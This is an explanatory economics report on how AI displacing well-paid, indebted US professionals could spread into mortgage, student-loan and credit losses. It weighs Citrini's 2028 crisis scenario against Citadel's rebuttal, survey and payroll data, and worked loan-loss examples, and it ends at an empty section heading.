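# Household Debt Exposure if AI Displaces Indebted Professional Workers

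## How professional job loss could become a debt problem

Household debt is what people owe on mortgages, student loans, credit cards, car loans and similar borrowing. In the United States, professionals such as software engineers, lawyers, accountants and managers owe a large share of it. They earn well, have high credit scores and seldom miss a payment. Lenders consider them among their safest customers, largely because they expect the salaries to continue. AI systems can now do a growing part of their work. If employers came to need far fewer professionals, the people they let go would still owe their debts but lose the income they had counted on to pay them. Displacement usually means losing a job, or most of its pay, because the employer no longer needs that person to do the work.

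For example, a senior product manager who earns $180,000 a year might buy a $750,000 home with 20% down and borrow the other $600,000 for thirty years at a fixed 6.5%. Her mortgage payment would be about $3,790 a month before property tax and insurance, roughly a quarter of her gross pay, which most lenders would accept. If her employer then gives her work to AI agents, she might look for a similar job for six months without success and end up driving for Uber at $45,000 a year. She would then earn $3,750 a month before tax, slightly less than her mortgage payment, which would not have changed.

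### The Citrini scenario

The loan in that example is hypothetical. The two salaries and the six-month search come from Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that spread quickly among investors after James van Geelen's research firm published it on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on two bad years, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Software and financial stocks nevertheless fell that week (Claims Journal, 2026).

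In the memo, US unemployment reaches 10.2% by mid-2028 and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. The cause is a loop in which companies lay off white-collar staff and spend part of the savings on AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies sell less and protect their margins by also cutting staff and buying AI. In this scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by roughly 3% to 4% because these workers are heavy spenders, but Citrini does not show how it derived this ratio.

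In this scenario, job losses take time to lead to missed debt payments. High earners first live on their savings, so spending looks normal for two or three quarters after the jobs have gone. During 2027 they draw on home-equity lines of credit (loans against the part of the home they own outright), withdraw money from retirement accounts and run up their credit cards, while still paying the mortgage. Delinquencies then jump in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin, though the national average stays within its historical range. By June 2028 home values are down 11% over the year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin.

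The memo's narrator says that the country is not yet in a full mortgage crisis, that delinquencies are well below their 2008 levels, and that the market will crack later in 2028 only if current fears come true. Some coverage went further. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in the *Fortune* article *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that the $13 trillion mortgage market "would fracture" in the scenario.

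### Six links that have to hold

The route from a layoff to a lender's loss has six steps, and evidence can count for or against each of them separately.

1. Jobs lost. Employers use AI to do professional work with far fewer people, and do it within a few years. If AI mostly helps the same people do more, or if firms adopt it slowly enough for retirements and ordinary turnover to absorb the change, the chain never starts.
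2. Income not recovered. The people who lose their jobs find only work that pays much less. This is what separates the scenario from an ordinary recession, in which a professional might be out of work for some months and then return to something like the old salary.
3. Savings run down. A household's liquid buffer is the money it can spend at once, measured in months of necessary outgoings. A large buffer postpones trouble and also hides it from anyone watching payment records.
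4. Payments missed. The mortgage is usually not the first bill to go. Greg Willett, chief economist of the rental insurance firm LeaseLock, expects most people to let credit cards and car loans lapse before it, in an article on AI and mortgages that the Washington news station WTOP carried. Missed mortgage payments do tend to follow the local job market: economists at the New York Fed, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, found higher flows into mortgage delinquency in counties where unemployment had risen more.
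5. House prices falling. Displaced owners sell, and the people who would normally buy from them work in the same industries and are losing pay too.
6. Lenders losing money and cutting credit. Once a sale no longer repays the loan, the lender takes a loss and becomes choosier about new borrowers. That removes more buyers from the housing market and more spending from the economy, which can cost further jobs.

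The full chain of six steps is less likely than any single step. If each step had a 70% chance of happening and the six were independent, all of them would happen only about 12% of the time. The true probability is higher than this calculation gives, by an unknown amount, because the steps are not independent. A shock big enough to keep professionals out of comparable work for years would also drain their savings and reduce the number of buyers for their homes. Some harms don't require all six steps, since a family can lose its home at the fourth even if its lender is repaid in full.

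### Citadel's reply, and what it leaves alone

The best-known answer came within days from the trading firm Citadel Securities. In Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), the strategist Frank Flight began with current data. Unemployment stood at 4.28%, job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and the share of people who used generative AI every day at work looked stable. He then argued that a technology which improves itself quickly need not spread through companies quickly. New tools have tended to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the remaining users gain less from them. Replacing white-collar work on a large scale would also take far more computing power than firms use now. The extra demand would raise its price, and where running the AI costs more than paying the worker, the firm keeps the worker. (Citrini's memo has an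 agent doing the $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month, so the two sides start a long way apart on this.)

Flight's other objection comes from national accounting. Everything an economy produces is bought by consumers, investing firms, the government or foreigners, so output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses. He accepts that wages could lose much of their share of income if AI cheaply replaced nearly all labour, but says that profits would still be spent, invested or taxed. Pierre Yared, then acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made the same accounting point to reporters and called the essay "science fiction". The objection applies to the early part of the memo, where output booms while consumers weaken. It is weaker against the later part, where real GDP is already shrinking by the spring of 2027.

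Of the six links, Citadel's reply disputes that the jobs will go, that the income will stay lost, and that lower spending will cause more layoffs. It doesn't address household savings, mortgage payments, house prices or lenders. The scenario's critics left its debt half almost unchallenged, mostly because they thought the first half would never happen.

Even if higher profits fully replaced lost wages in the national total, they would go to shareholders and would not directly help the product manager pay her mortgage. Citadel and Lichtenberg both point out that cheaper goods stretch a smaller income further. That would help her buy groceries, but her fixed-rate mortgage payment would still be $3,790. Strong total demand would help her indirectly by creating other jobs and supporting the value of her home, which is a point in Citadel's favour.

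The memo's mechanism also has some support. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that choose how much of their workforce to replace. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a fraction of the lost spending, since the rest falls on its rivals. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, even when they foresee the drop in demand. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how large the effect would be. The historical parallel is the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when British output per head grew and wages stagnated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had raised it in support of Citrini's argument. The episode shows that wages can lag behind output for a long time, but not that mass unemployment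 follows.

Another critic, Salman Ahmed of Fidelity International, expected politicians to protect displaced workers, if only because governments need taxpayers. If they did so quickly and generously, benefits would replace some of the lost pay and weaken the second link. It is unclear how much they would replace for someone who had earned $180,000.

Nothing like the unemployment in the memo has appeared. The American rate fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the labour force shrank by 178,000. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) said in May that job losses from AI could come before the gains, but that there was no conclusive evidence of this yet. That is only weak reassurance, because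 the existing estimates are imprecise. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) re-estimated two comparisons of employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Neither was precise enough to rule out that all the working time people report saving with AI had turned into lost employment.

### The credit terms, on one loan

When the product manager took out her mortgage, she was a prime borrower, meaning she had a high credit score and a clean payment record. If she misses a payment, she becomes delinquent. Lenders measure delinquency in days (30, 60, 90 and so on) and call it "serious" from 90 days. A loan is in default when the lender treats the failure to repay as lasting, usually after 90 to 180 days of missed payments, depending on the loan. Many delinquent borrowers catch up and never default.

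The probability of default, or PD, is the chance that a borrower defaults within a stated period, normally a year. Loss given default, or LGD, is the share of the balance that the lender loses after a default, net of what it recovers. For a mortgage the recovery comes mainly from selling the home, so LGD depends heavily on the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the balance divided by what the home is worth. Hers starts at $600,000 / $750,000, or 80%. Suppose that repossession, legal costs and a hurried sale eat up 20% of the home's value. The lender's position then depends on what house prices have done:

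| Fall in house prices | Home value | LTV | Sale proceeds after costs | Lender's loss | LGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $750,000 | 80% | $600,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 10% | $675,000 | 89% | $540,000 | $60,000 | 10% |
| 20% | $600,000 | 100% | $480,000 | $120,000 | 20% |
| 30% | $525,000 | 114% | $420,000 | $180,000 | 30% |

With stable prices she loses her house and the lender loses nothing. Lenders combine the measures into an expected loss:

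expected loss = PD × LGD × balance

Suppose that when the lender makes the loan, it assumes a PD of 0.5% a year and a cautious LGD of 10%. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.10 × $600,000, or $300 a year, which the interest easily covers. After her displacement, in a city where prices have fallen by 20%, the PD might be 10% and the LGD 20%. The expected loss is then $12,000 a year, forty times as much, and the lender cannot raise the rate on a fixed-rate loan to cover it. These inputs are illustrative, but lost jobs, lower pay and empty savings accounts generally push up PD, while falling house prices push up LGD. When both happen in the same place, the two increases multiply. Bank stress tests, which calculate losses under an assumed bad scenario, follow the same order. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes them as turning an economic scenario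 into PDs and LGDs, then into credit losses, and finally into the capital a bank has left.

### Why a sound loan can fail

A mortgage lender checks a borrower's income once, before making a loan that can last thirty years. It bases its decision on pay slips, past repayments and the down payment, but the borrower's pay can change a month later. A credit score reflects how someone has handled debt so far and a pay slip shows current pay, so neither helps much in predicting whether the borrower's occupation will pay as well in ten years.

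The lending before 2008 had a different weakness. Many of the borrowers who got into trouble were subprime, with small down payments or shaky finances, and a careful lender could have seen the danger at the time. Citrini draws the contrast a little too neatly when it says that the loans of 2008 were bad from the start, while those in its scenario "were good on day one". NBER's *The Risks and Rewards of Homeownership* found that foreclosure risk was highest for mortgages that began in 2006, and that homes being worth less than the loan explained only a small part of that risk. The rest largely reflected risks that were visible before the loan and others that lenders could hardly have identified, such as future job loss. So some sound loans also failed in that crisis. An AI shock to professional pay would make the hidden risks the main ones.

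Stricter lending standards help only with risks that lenders can see when someone applies for a loan. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) estimate that government policy directly influenced about 89% of the mortgages Americans used to buy homes from 2018 to 2024, chiefly through the rules of federal agencies and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy loans from lenders. These shared rules keep out many borrowers like those who defaulted after 2006, but they also apply the same assumption about steady income to most of the market.

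That matters because lenders rely on defaults being scattered. Out of 1,000 loans with a PD of 0.5%, about five default in a year. If 100 of the borrowers work in an occupation that AI undercuts, and their PD rises to 10%, the total is between 14 and 15, nearly three times as many, even though only a tenth of the loans changed. If those 100 also live in the same few neighbourhoods, their homes come up for sale together. Citrini lists local industrial collapses, such as Texas oil in the 1980s and Michigan cars in 2009, among the causes of earlier mortgage crises and says that none of those causes applies to the crisis it describes. Yet its delinquencies begin in four expensive places that depend on technology and finance, so the Texas and Michigan cases are its closest precedents.

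## What professionals owe, and who bears the risk

American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, and 5% of that debt was delinquent. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, reported for Reuters that the delinquent share had risen by 0.3 percentage points in three months. It was still about where it stood before the pandemic and far below its level in the financial crisis. Mortgages make up 70% of the total, going by the balances in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026):

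| Type of debt | Balance, September 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13,374 billion | 70% |
| Car loans | $1,734 billion | 9% |
| Student loans | $1,656 billion | 9% |
| Credit cards | $1,285 billion | 7% |
| Home-equity lines of credit | $481 billion | 3% |
| Other loans (the remainder) | about $575 billion | 3% |

Mortgage balances grew by $257 billion in the quarter, but about half of that was old debt returning to credit reports after a reporting gap, so the increase overstates new borrowing.

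### What the credit records leave out

The New York Fed gets these totals from credit reports held by the credit bureau Equifax. Its panel follows a random 5% of people who have a social security number and a credit report, plus everyone else at their addresses, about 44 million people each quarter. The data dictionary in the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) lists balances, credit limits, days late, foreclosures, bankruptcies, collections and a credit score, but not income or occupation. The published charts also split borrowers by age and state. If 50,000 software engineers lost their jobs, nothing in the panel would change until they borrowed more or missed a payment, and even then nobody could tell from it that they were engineers.

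Researchers partly get round this by using the average income of a borrower's neighbourhood. New York Fed economists used this method to report that mortgage delinquency was rising most in low-income areas with worsening job markets, according to KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*. The method is imprecise for the present question, because it classes an unemployed lawyer in a rich neighbourhood as high-income. Banks can measure income more directly for their own customers. Researchers at JPMorganChase combined credit bureau records with data on borrowers' incomes, and found that the highest earners with student loans were 45% more likely to be overdue in 2025 than in 2019.

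### Debt by income and education

The best public source on who owes what is the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which the Federal Reserve interviews a sample of American families every three years. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026) presents the 2025 results. About 77% of families had some debt. The median family with debt spent 15.4% of its pre-tax income on debt payments, up from 13.4% in 2022, according to *More US families face heavy debt payments despite rising wealth* (Nordqvist, 2026). The share of families spending more than 40% rose from 6.5% to 8.6%.

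The typical family with debt, which spends 15.4% of its income on payments, would therefore have to lose just over 60% of that income before its payments reached 40% of what was left. The product manager with the $600,000 mortgage would reach that level after a smaller loss. She pays about $45,500 a year on that loan alone, a quarter of her $180,000 salary, so a pay cut to about $114,000 would bring her mortgage payments to 40% of her income.

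The survey would be slow to show this, because the Fed uses income for the calendar year before the interview. If she lost her job in February and was interviewed in June, her measured ratio would still be 25%. The measure also leaves out rent and car leases.

Professionals stand out most in student debt. Using the 2019 survey, Sandy Baum and Adam Looney of the Brookings Institution found in 2020 that households with a graduate degree owed 56% of all education debt, though only about 14% of adults held such a degree. The top 40% of households by income owed almost 60% of the debt and made almost three-quarters of the payments. These figures are old and predate the long pandemic pause on federal loan payments, but they show why a shock to lawyers and consultants would reach student loans quickly.

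High earners also owe a disproportionate share of mortgage debt, since they are more likely to own a home and their homes cost more. The top fifth of households by income owe well over a third of it in the Fed's distributional accounts, which scale the survey up to match national totals. Middle earners, however, are the most likely to carry a credit card balance from month to month, while many high earners pay in full. The median balance among families that carried one was $3,100 in 2025 and the mean was $8,000, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Federal Reserve Counted America's Wealth* (2026). These balances are small beside a professional salary but expensive to carry, as the average card rate rose from 14.6% to 21.4% between the two surveys.

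"High-income" and "graduate" are only stand-ins for "professional". The survey asks about occupation, but its public files sort jobs into a few broad groups, and a family in the top tenth by income might live on the earnings of a surgeon, a software engineer or a plumber with ten employees. The survey is also infrequent. The next round is due in 2028, and its results would probably come out in 2029, after the date Citrini's memo gives for its crisis.

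Two of the 2025 findings are easy to misread. The share of families that had been late on a loan payment rose from 12.2% to 19.6%, and Cox (2026), in *Americans’ debt problems are flashing a warning*, noted that families were likelier to be behind than at any time since the 2010 survey. That share is far above the New York Fed's 5% because it counts families who fell behind at some point, including on small loans, whereas the 5% counts dollars that are past due now. The mean income of the top tenth fell 14% between 2021 and 2024, but largely because of lower capital gains and business income, so the fall is not clear evidence of early displacement.

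### Where exposed jobs and mortgages overlap

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A high score does not predict whether employers will replace workers or workers will get more done. Researchers can estimate each county's exposure by combining these scores with official counts of how many people there do each job.

In 2025, Mark Muro and colleagues at the Brookings Institution estimated how exposed workers were to AI in American counties and metropolitan areas. They started from task ratings by OpenAI researchers, who had counted a task as exposed if an AI system could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They used these ratings to score each occupation, then weighted the scores by the local mix of jobs. In San Jose, 43% of workers were in jobs where AI could change at least half of the tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas.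 San Francisco, New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, also ranked near the top, whereas in earlier automation the exposed places were factory towns.

Several of these cities are also among the most expensive places in the country to buy a home, so their professionals tend to carry large mortgages. Citrini put its first delinquencies in mostly the same places. But the gap between San Jose and Las Vegas is only 12 points, which is too small to treat one city as safe and the other as doomed. The ratings also date from 2023 and probably understate what current systems can do.

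Comparing a map of exposure with a map of debt also can't establish that the exposed people are the indebted ones. If 40% of a county's workers have exposed jobs and 50% have a mortgage, the share in both groups could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It would be 20% if exposure and having a mortgage were unrelated. The true share is probably above 20% in a place like San Jose, given what engineers earn and what houses cost there, but measuring it would require records that link each person's job to their loan.

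The data firm FoundIt came somewhat closer in an Australian study, which Martin (2026) described in November in *Mortgage belt suburbs most exposed to AI job risk*. The firm combined government modelling of AI's effect on jobs with census and mortgage data to find suburbs with both many white-collar workers in exposed industries and many recent buyers with high loan-to-value ratios. It rated hundreds of suburbs high-risk, mostly in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Perth. Sydney had 45, including Kellyville-West, where managers and professionals make up over half of employed residents and owners without a mortgage hold just 17% of homes.

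Taking debt into account changes the ranking. Brisbane had 15 high-risk suburbs, but FoundIt's head of research, Kent Lardner, thought the city was better protected than Sydney or Melbourne because many of its recent arrivals had sold homes in the south and brought the equity with them. Among places with similar jobs, those with more mortgage-free owners would also cope better. Lardner expected slower wage growth to do more harm than redundancies. Slower wage growth is milder and more likely than the scenario in Citrini's memo.

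FoundIt's suburb figures are still averages, and the study identifies where displacement would hurt most without estimating how likely residents are to lose their jobs. In the United States, the exposed places show no sign of trouble so far. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, compared the share of mortgage debt at least 90 days late across states and found that no state really stood out, unlike during the housing bust, when Nevada, California, Florida and Arizona did.

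### Equity, cheap loans and good credit scores

American mortgage borrowers are better protected than they were in 2007. Most recent mortgages have gone to people with credit scores above 760, according to McBride, and almost none to people below 620. The Federal Reserve's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households*, a chapter of its May 2026 financial stability report, found that borrowers with prime scores owed most household debt, that mortgage balances were low relative to home values, and that very few owners owed more than their home was worth. In the 2025 survey, the median owner had $230,000 of equity. The distress the Federal Reserve found was among recent buyers with small down payments, especially those with loans from two government programmes, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

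Many homeowners also have low-rate mortgages. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage was near 3% in 2021, 4.2% at the time of the 2022 survey, and 6.7% in 2025. Roughly half of all outstanding mortgages still had a rate below 4% in 2025. Moving would mean giving up the old loan for a more expensive one, a situation economists call "rate lock".

Suppose the product manager's neighbour bought an identical $750,000 home at the end of 2021, also with 20% down, but at a 3% mortgage rate. His payment is $2,530 a month, about $1,260 less than hers. After five years he owes about $533,000, and if the home is now worth $900,000, his loan-to-value ratio is 59%. If he loses his job and the house sells in a hurry, with the same 20% of its value lost to costs, the sale brings in $720,000, which repays the loan and leaves him $187,000. House prices would have to drop by about 26% before his lender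 lost anything on such a sale.

The neighbour is at more risk than his lender, which is very safe. On a $45,000 income, his cheap mortgage would still take 67% of his pay before tax. To use his equity for the monthly payments, he would have to sell the house or borrow against it. A bank will want to see a pay slip before it opens a line of credit, so he would have to open one while he still had his job.

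More owners are drawing on home-equity lines. Balances rose by $23 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which International Business Times' *Americans Tap Home Equity At Fastest Pace In 21 Years* (2026) linked to high mortgage rates. An owner with a 3% mortgage who needs cash has good reason to take a second loan rather than refinance the first at a higher rate. The rise therefore matches the prediction for 2027 in Citrini's memo but isn't much evidence for it. The total balance, $481 billion, is still less than 4% of what Americans owe on their mortgages.

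The Fed's overall view had barely changed by November. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the latest financial stability report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Fed judged that household debt was moderate, households' capacity to repay remained solid and most homeowners had substantial equity. House prices were still high relative to rents and were growing slowly.

The statement that most debt is prime fairly describes households whose jobs hold. It is less informative about a shock to professional pay, partly because the Fed sorts borrowers by their current credit score. A prime borrower who stops paying soon leaves the prime group, so most debt would still be classed as prime until borrowers began missing payments. The Fed attributes part of a recent rise in subprime debt to this kind of migration.

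The other is that its debt service ratio divides all the required debt payments in the country by all the disposable income, including dividends and interest. If wages fell for one household in twenty while profits rose for others, the ratio might hardly move. The ratio suits Citadel's question about the economy as a whole, but it would not show the product manager's difficulty.

### Who takes the loss

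When a home sale doesn't cover the mortgage, the loss often falls on someone other than the company that made the loan. Roughly two-thirds of American home mortgage debt is in agency mortgages, which Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government body guarantees. In 2026 Fannie and Freddie could buy loans of up to $832,750 in most counties and up to $1,249,125 in the most expensive ones. Larger loans are called jumbo mortgages, and banks usually keep them. Non-QM mortgages fall outside the standard "qualified mortgage" rules, often because the borrower is self-employed and proves income with bank statements. Lenders generally sell these loans to investors.

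| Loan | Who takes the first loss | Who is next |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie or Freddie, 20% or more down | Fannie or Freddie, with investors who took on part of the risk | The Treasury |
| Fannie or Freddie, under 20% down | A private mortgage insurer, up to a limit | Fannie or Freddie |
| FHA or VA | The federal programme, in whole or part | Taxpayers |
| Jumbo | The bank that holds the loan | Its shareholders and creditors |
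| Non-QM | Investors in the riskiest bonds | Investors in the safer bonds |

The product manager's $600,000 mortgage is small enough for Fannie or Freddie to buy, and she put down 20%, so she needs no mortgage insurance. If prices fall by 20% and she defaults, Fannie or Freddie bears the $120,000 loss calculated earlier. If she had put down only 10% and borrowed $675,000, she would have had to pay for insurance, which typically covers 25% of the lender's claim on such a loan. The same forced sale would bring in $480,000 and leave a loss of $195,000. The insurer would pay about $169,000 of it, leaving Fannie or Freddie with $26,000. In a severe fall, Fannie or Freddie therefore loses more than four times as much on the loan with the larger down payment, because that loan is uninsured.

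Mortgage insurance covers losses only if the insurer can pay. Mortgage insurers hold one kind of risk, so they all have bad years at the same time, and after 2008 several could not pay their claims in full. The government also had to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, taking control of both in September 2008, and the Treasury has backed them ever since. In a large enough shock, taxpayers would ultimately bear the losses on most professionals' mortgages.

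Banks' losses would be largest on loans that carry no guarantee. Jumbo mortgages are concentrated in expensive cities, which are largely the places with the highest exposure scores. Their borrowers generally made large down payments, but engineers in San Jose share an industry as well as a housing market, so layoffs could coincide with falling home prices. Home-equity lines are riskier for the bank because the first mortgage is repaid first. If the neighbour with the 3% loan had drawn $100,000 on a line before losing his job, and his home then lost 25% of its value, a hurried sale would bring in $540,000. Of that, $533,000 would go to the first mortgage, and the bank behind the line would recover about $7,000, a 93% loss.

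Banks also hold much of the credit card debt, which is unsecured, so they have no home to sell if borrowers default. The federal government made the great majority of student loans and would take most of the losses on them.

Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect monthly payments, are also at risk. They often have to pass payments on to investors even when a borrower has stopped paying, usually for four months on a Fannie or Freddie loan. They eventually get this money back, but many are not banks and have no deposits to draw on in the meantime. A sudden wave of missed payments could therefore leave them short of cash well before the losses are known.

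### Loans that reset

The 30-year fixed rate is unusual outside the United States. Canadian borrowers typically repay over 25 or 30 years but fix the rate for five years or less, then renew at the rates available at that time. British borrowers usually fix for two or five years, then move to their lender's standard variable rate, which tends to be much higher, unless they arrange a new deal. Most Australian mortgages have variable rates, so payments change within weeks of a change in the central bank's rate.

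Suppose a Canadian borrowed C$600,000 over 25 years at 2%, with the rate fixed for five years. The payment is about C$2,540 a month. At renewal the balance is C$503,000, and a new rate of 4.5% would raise the payment by a quarter, to C$3,180, though the borrower may earn no more than before. A job loss in the same year would come on top of the higher payment. The Bank of Canada expects the last of the pandemic-era renewals to be over by the second half of 2027, according to Canadian Mortgage Professional (2026). The Bank's deputy governor Toni Gravelle said in May that the most indebted households had very little flexibility to cope with a job loss.

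Displaced borrowers may also have less bargaining power at renewal. Lenders in Canada and Britain normally offer existing borrowers a new rate without checking their income again, but a new lender will want proof of income. Someone without a salary may therefore have to accept the current lender's offer.

Variable rates can rise quickly, as they have in Australia. Martin reports that the Reserve Bank raised its cash rate on 3 November for the fifth time in 2026, to 4.85%, its highest level since 2008. The polling firm Roy Morgan estimated that 31.8% of owner-occupiers with mortgages were already at risk of mortgage stress in September, before that increase. Roy Morgan considers job loss a bigger threat to repayments than higher rates.

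These loans have one advantage in a slump. If AI displaced enough people to weaken the whole economy and inflation were low enough, central banks would probably cut rates, and the Australian borrower's payment would fall automatically. The American with a fixed loan would have to refinance to get the lower rate, and an ordinary refinancing requires qualifying again. The product manager would be applying on a $45,000 income for a loan with payments of more than $34,000 a year, even at 4%.

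## What displaced professionals lose in pay

In the first two links of the chain, professionals lose their jobs and then fail to recover their old income. Payroll and survey data on AI and jobs cover only the four years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to late 2026. Data on earnings after a layoff cover half a century, but nearly all of those workers lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

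### The job market in late 2026

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that revisions also took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October. The November loss is not statistically significant, because government statisticians use a threshold of about 122,000 jobs for monthly changes in their employer survey. The sectors that shrank most were leisure and hospitality, transport and warehousing, and government, which employ few indebted software engineers.

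In October, the unemployment rate was 2.6% for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree and 3.4% for everyone in that age group, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs since a low point a year earlier. The information industry, which includes software publishers and the media, had lost about 33,000 in three months.

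The unemployment rate does not capture pay cuts, because the survey counts anyone who did any paid work in the reference week as employed. The product manager in the Citrini example would add to the graduate unemployment rate during her six-month job search, but not after she began driving for Uber at a quarter of her old salary.

Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the job market "low hire, low fire". Workers in such a market are less likely to be laid off, but those looking for a job have a hard time finding one. In October, 2 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, more than a quarter of the unemployed.

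Recent college graduates are in the second group. In the New York Fed's latest figures, 5.2% of them were unemployed, a lower share than before, and 42.5% of those in work had jobs that do not usually need a degree (Fingerlakes1.com, *College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026). Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when many executives had predicted one. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in relative unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it was still not significantly higher than in earlier summers.

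### Fewer young people hired

Payroll records show a clearer effect on the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. In the August 2026 version, they follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare headcounts with those in November 2022.

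Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025.

Among workers aged 35 to 49, by contrast, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. In a regression comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap is 17.9 percentage points at ages 22 to 25 and close to zero at ages 35 to 40. The estimate for the older group has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss of mid-career jobs.

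Headcount can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both and found that hiring rates for more and less exposed young workers diverged after 2022. Separations (departures of any kind) fell everywhere, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay did not drop. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar pattern in exposed occupations, with fewer young people entering, no extra departures and no rise in youth unemployment.

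The distinction between slower hiring and layoffs matters for household debt. The typical American first-time home buyer was 40 in 2025, according to the National Association of Realtors. A 23-year-old who can't get hired by a software firm is unlikely to have a mortgage, though he may well have a student loan. Slower hiring also affects established borrowers indirectly, because someone laid off at 42 has to find a new employer in the same market.

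Whether AI caused the shortfall is still in dispute, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt some industries more than others, but controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes the 17.9-point gap. Controlling for remote work reduces it to about 15 points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9.1 points, and with all the controls together it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of the education control could mean that the job market has worsened for young graduates in general, for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, in which case the control removes part of the effect it was supposed to isolate. The exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun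 to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly in the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

The best evidence that AI reduced young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes estimates of how often users hand a task over to Claude and how often they work on it together. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users often handed tasks over. It didn't fall in the same way where they mostly used Claude as a helper, and among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher where this kind of use was more common. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

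### Coders

Programmers are a better test case for mortgage debt than new graduates, since many are mid-career and well paid. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto identified the occupations in which programming matters most, about 3.7% of all jobs, and tracked them through eleven years of the government's monthly household survey. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before November 2022 and by about 1% afterwards.

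Some of that slowdown might have come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. For example, if a firm with 1,000 workers, 400 of them coders, grew to 1,100 workers, the benchmark would be 440 coders. If the firm had only 410, the shortfall of 30 would be due to something specific to coding. Relative to this benchmark, coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it did before.

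Over three years, a gap of that size adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs, but Crane and Soto do not believe that AI has eliminated that many jobs. Coder employment was still growing, and many of the people who would have become coders presumably took other work, some of it good. A mortgage lender has much less reason to worry about a job that a firm never created than about one that a borrower has lost.

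Other changes also affected the software business in 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March, customers returned to spending offline after the pandemic, and a tax change forced companies to spread the deduction for research spending, including developers' salaries, over several years. The benchmark controls for anything that hit whole industries equally, but it can't control for the tax change, which made developers in particular more expensive. Two findings weigh against the tax explanation. The slowdown also appears in industries that employ few coders, where research deductions should matter less, and the shortfall among young workers in the ADP data kept widening for a year after Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

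The estimate is also somewhat fragile. When the two economists made their group of coding occupations a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results stayed negative but about half lost statistical significance. A formal test put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, but the gap on the chart opens only in mid-2024. AI is a plausible cause of part of the slowdown, but the data do not yet show how much. Employers' reports suggest a small effect so far. Cook noted in her May speech that the vast majority of small businesses in a 2025 Federal Reserve survey said AI had not changed their labour costs.

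### Layoffs of established workers

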